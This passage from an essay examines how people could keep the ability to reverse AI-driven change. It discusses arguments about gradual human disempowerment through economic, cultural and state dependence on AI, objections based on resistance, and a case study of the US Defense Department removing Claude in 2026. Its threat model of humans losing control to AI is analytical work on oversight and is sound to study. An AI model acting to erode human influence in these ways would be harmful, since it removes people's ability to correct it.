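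The government's reasons to step in and look after its people also depend partly on their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits could come to resemble an oil state, which relies on oil revenue and can also use it to keep powerful families and the army loyal.

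Suppose, as an invented example, that wages supply 70 of every 100 euros in tax. A general strike that halved wages would cost the government 35 euros. If AI profits later supplied 70 and wages only 30, the same strike would cost it 15. People could still strike and vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could shift the burden from the economy to the state, because people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Rules against manipulative AI content could similarly give officials more power over what people read. Giving voters more power over officials would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

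Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't expect the economy, culture and the state to keep one another in check automatically. Influence over one can be used to affect the others, for any purpose. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking.

### What resistance could change

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have always interpreted new technologies, organised around them and fought over them. Jedlička borrows from Alex Roland's book on military technology the image of an invention opening a door, with people deciding whether to walk through it.

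People may also react before the technology arrives. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Likewise, if people expect AI to replace most workers soon, mass protests might follow, or some countries might restrict AI while others press ahead. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and argues that it could divert or reverse the path that gradual scenarios describe.

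The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss opposition. They argue that strikes lose their force once AI can do the work, and that police equipped with AI might predict a protest and stop it. But they give much less attention to the period before that, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders, so Jedlička has found a gap. Jedlička's list of social processes also includes lock-in and people's attachment to AI, both of which could make a reversal harder.

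Measuring how much further loss each loss causes could, in principle, settle the disagreement. If people lose 10 points of influence in the economy and each loss causes another 60% as large, the total loss is 10 + 6 + 3.6 + ..., or 25 points. If resistance halved that percentage to 30%, the total would be about 14. If each loss caused a larger one, the losses would continue until an outside force stopped them or people had no influence left to lose.

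Kulveit and colleagues show plausible ways for losses to spread. They don't estimate this factor, but they propose measurements that might help to estimate it. Jedlička shows that any estimate has to subtract the effect of resistance, but doesn't establish that this effect is large enough. Resistance also requires the same four steps as any other reversal: people who want to limit AI have to notice what they are losing, win the authority to act, bear the burden and enforce the limit.

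### Removing Claude from American defence systems

The US government's attempt to remove Anthropic's Claude from its defence systems tests these steps under fairly favourable conditions. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

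The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the instructions to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from sensitive systems. He also said Anthropic would keep providing services for no more than six months, which put the deadline at 27 August. A memorandum in early March gave the department's branches 180 days, until about the start of September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the only exemptions were for critical work with no viable alternative.

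Some civilian agencies needed only days to stop using Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The military took much longer. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline.

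It gave no reason for the delay. A BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, quotes people who said staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Other reports and court records point to four kinds of obstacle.

The technical obstacle to replacing Claude was its integration into other systems. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence and identifying targets, used prompts and workflows its developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department says it finished the whole job in just over seven months, so either the estimate was too high or the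 department sped up its checks. The department and its contractors could readily switch Claude off because they controlled their own copies, and the court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

Contractors had trouble working out what the ban covered. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but government lawyers later described a much narrower ban. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that one of the two designations did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The contract with Anthropic seems to have been less of a problem, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help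 with the move.

Military operations were a third obstacle, because the war with Iran began the day after the order. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing its Anthropic tools (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Military Times found that some users were delaying in the hope that the dispute would end, while others had complied and gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

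The legal position also kept changing, because the government had used two laws and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. After an early ruling in California, the government cleared its staff and contractors to continue using Claude, as AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports. On 27 August, the day the six months ran out, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That decision lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

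Neither court required the department to keep Claude, and the California judge wrote that the department was free to choose its own supplier. The lawsuits therefore made the scope of the ban uncertain but did not prevent Claude's removal. They are not over, since Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

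Little is publicly known about what remains in use. Michael said in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago", which is hard to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who described people using Claude through Maven during the dispute. When a television interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the department was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities" or supply-chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That answer leaves other uses open. The California court also cited news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The October statement doesn't settle whether that use has stopped.

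The department missed its deadline even though its task was easier than the health service's. It was acting on a public quarrel, so it did not have to discover a hidden fault. It also had orders from the president, a very large budget, a supplier willing to help and several competing models to choose from.

It also replaced one company's AI with AI from others, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, rather than returning to working without AI. This met the Future-choice requirement, though slowly. It was at most a partial reversal under the Undo requirement, because the military depends on AI as much as before and cannot take back any strike that Claude helped to plan.

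Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. By contrast, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

### When one capacity can replace another

A backup helps most at the weakest step. Suppose the health service has only a 20% chance of noticing a fault in its software and a 90% chance of success at each later step, which gives it about a 15% chance of overall success. It could pay a neighbouring region's radiologists 50,000 euros to reread 2,000 old scans, at 25 euros each. If they had an independent 50% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that somebody noticed would rise to 60% and the chance of overall success to about 44%. Most of that gain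 would disappear if the neighbours used the same software and were just as out of practice.

Strong institutions can also make a change reversible when the economics alone would not. A government can require every hospital to keep some human readers and spread the cost among taxpayers. Sometimes it can also compel a supplier to provide its product. Before the ban, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. A regional health service has no such power, but a national government might use a similar law to stop a supplier from withdrawing its product from hospitals.

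An institution can also partly replace physical reversal. A regulator could keep an open scan-reading model out of hospitals, because hospitals are few, need licences and are easy to inspect.

An institution cannot restore a lost skill just by ordering it. A government that voted tomorrow to restore unaided scan-reading could pay for the training, but it would still wait five years for the first new radiologists. A law also can't help much if the harm happens faster than the legislature can act. And a regulator that relied on AI to judge AI might have lost the same ability as the hospitals it was supposed to help.

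In Kulveit and colleagues' example, the government that pays everyone an income has the money and authority to make up for lost wages. But people can rely on it only if it still has reasons to listen to them, and their loss of economic influence may have removed some of those reasons. A strong institution is therefore a good substitute for people's lost ability to undo an economic change only if its accountability doesn't depend on the influence they have lost.

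### What to protect first

Under the Future-choice requirement, independent judgement is the most urgent capacity, because people who cannot tell that something is wrong will not use any other power they have. They next need the authority to act on that judgement and at least one ready alternative. The Defense Department had the authority, but it had to prepare other models for classified work after the order, and would probably have finished sooner had it already approved a second one. The equivalent for a whole country is to protect people's leverage over the state before they need it to repair losses elsewhere.

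The Undo requirement makes every step necessary for every harmful change, so it gives less guidance about which step matters most. A sensible approach is to first protect whatever would take longest to recover or could never be replaced. For the health service, that means experienced radiologists and the ability to train more, followed by patients' old scans and a record of which version of the software read each one. Money is less urgent because the region can borrow it later.

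Both requirements depend on the old scans, but to different extents. A sample of 2,000 might be enough to decide whether to keep the software, but the service would need to have kept every scan to find every patient the software had failed.
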